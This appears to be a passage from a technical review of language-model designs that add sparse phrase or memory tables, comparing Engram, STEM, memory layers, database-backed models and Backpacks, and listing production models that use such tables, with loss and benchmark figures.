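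Engram beat the mixture of experts of the same size on every benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report. Their abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0. The gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test, is 3.4. Validation loss fell only slightly, from 1.634 to 1.622, whereas moving from the dense model to the mixture of experts had lowered it from 1.768 to 1.634.

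Enlarging the tables lowered the loss again, to 1.610, but the resulting 39.5-billion-parameter model scored worse than the smaller Engram model on both programming tests. On MBPP, it also scored slightly below the mixture of experts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger tables needed more training.

They also varied how the parameters that a token leaves unused were split between experts and tables. In models with about 10 billion parameters, loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 20% of these unused parameters in tables. Loss rose again as the tables' share grew, and at about 60% it was roughly back to the level of experts alone. Tables can replace some experts, but they can't do the computation that depends on context.

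The division of parameters that gives the lowest loss may not give the best task performance. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Alibaba, 2026) reports that as a phrase table grew, loss kept falling but benchmark accuracy levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the best settings for loss and accuracy differed.

The tables need not occupy scarce memory on the graphics processor. The phrases in a text determine which rows the model will need, so a server can fetch those rows from ordinary memory while the first layers are running. When Cheng and colleagues tested this with a 100-billion-parameter table, the number of tokens processed per second fell by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

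### Moving facts into a database

Limited memory language models, which look facts up in an external database, are harder to place in such comparisons because the database does not count as parameters. Zhao, Feldman and their colleagues trained models that, with their databases, beat ordinary models of the same architecture on factual tests and roughly matched them on general language understanding.

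Without the database, the models designed to use it scored below the ordinary models on most of the factual tests. Running the design also takes extra computation and storage, which those scores don't measure. The model has to write a query for each fact, which lengthens its output, and the server has to store and search tens or hundreds of millions of records.

### When do restrictions cost ability?

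These results suggest that restricting the information that passes through a network tends to reduce capability, while adding a table that the model reads sparsely tends to improve it but requires more storage. Comparisons between whole designs are a poor test of this because the designs differ in many other ways, but a few experiments change only one thing within a design.

The cleanest comparison is between STEM and a variant of it. STEM normally computes the gate from the context and multiplies it by a vector from the table. Sadhukhan and colleagues also tested a variant that takes the gate from the table and computes the vector from the context. Total size and computation stayed the same, but average accuracy fell from 50.90% to 49.10%. That is below the dense model's 49.72%, so the extra parameters did not make up for losing a gate that responds to context.

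Memory layers show a similar limit. Berges and colleagues' memory layers share one pool of slots, so each additional layer replaces a feed-forward step without enlarging the memory. Their best arrangement of three layers had a loss of 2.06, compared with 2.11 for either one layer or six. Gupta and colleagues also found that a memory harmed their small model when it replaced feed-forward steps, but not when they added it alongside them.

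Severely restricting a component with a codebook can be harmless if the information has another route or the task doesn't need it. In the finite-state experiment, codebooks with k = 1 on the attention heads alone barely reduced the share of valid transitions, from 96.8% without codebooks to 96.4%. The feed-forward layers had no codebooks, so they could still pass on whatever the model needed. In the one-layer story model, feed-forward codebooks with k = 100 caused no loss of capability.

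In Backpacks, the sense vectors add parameters, while the final sum restricts how the model can use them. These effects roughly cancel out on OpenWebText, but on BLiMP, which tests grammar, the restriction outweighs the added parameters. The restriction also makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate, so removing it to improve the model's grammar would weaken the guarantee about what an edit changes.

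Engram outperformed a mixture-of-experts model without extra parameters, so its benefit does not come only from storing more. It gained more on reasoning (5.0 points on BBH) than on factual recall (1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA). This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' view that the tables reduce the work of the early layers, leaving more of the network for other processing.

### Phrase tables in production models

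Large models already use such tables. Google's Gemma 3n models, made for phones and other small devices, have a table of token vectors for each layer. But Sadhukhan and colleagues note that these vectors have only 256 numbers, in a model whose feed-forward layers use 16,384. Phrase tables followed in 2026, and developers have confirmed in their reports that three models use them.

| Model | Parameters outside the tables | Parameters in the tables | Tables' share of total (%) | Parameters used per token |
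|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 37.1B | 31.4B | 46 | 2.9B to 4.5B |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B | 196B | 26 | 8B for reading, 16B for writing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B | 51B | 29 | 6B |

*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* presents LongCat-Flash-Lite, which the Chinese company Meituan built with tables because it considered them a better use of parameters than more experts. For comparison, Meituan also trained a version with additional experts instead of tables, using the same number of parameters and the same data. LongCat-Flash-Lite devotes a much larger share of its parameters to tables than would be best according to Cheng and colleagues' results, but its tables work differently and feed only the input of the first layer.

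DeepSeek adopted its own Engram design "to strengthen model capabilities", according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens at two layers and stores each parameter in one byte, so the tables take up about 196 gigabytes of ordinary memory. DeepSeek left out the original design's small convolution because the gain did not justify the added complexity. Leaving it out also removes one way a rewritten row could affect later positions.

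Alibaba's developers wanted to add parameters to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a negligible increase in computation and delay. The model has one table layer, near the input, and that layer's rows also come from ordinary memory.

It is hard to tell from these models' overall results how much the tables contribute. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on eight of fourteen benchmarks with about a ninth of the training computation, and the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is comparable to a model three times its size. But both developers changed the attention mechanism and several other parts at the same time, and DeepSeek also credits better training data. Metis-1.6's developers tried a phrase memory without success and dropped it before release.
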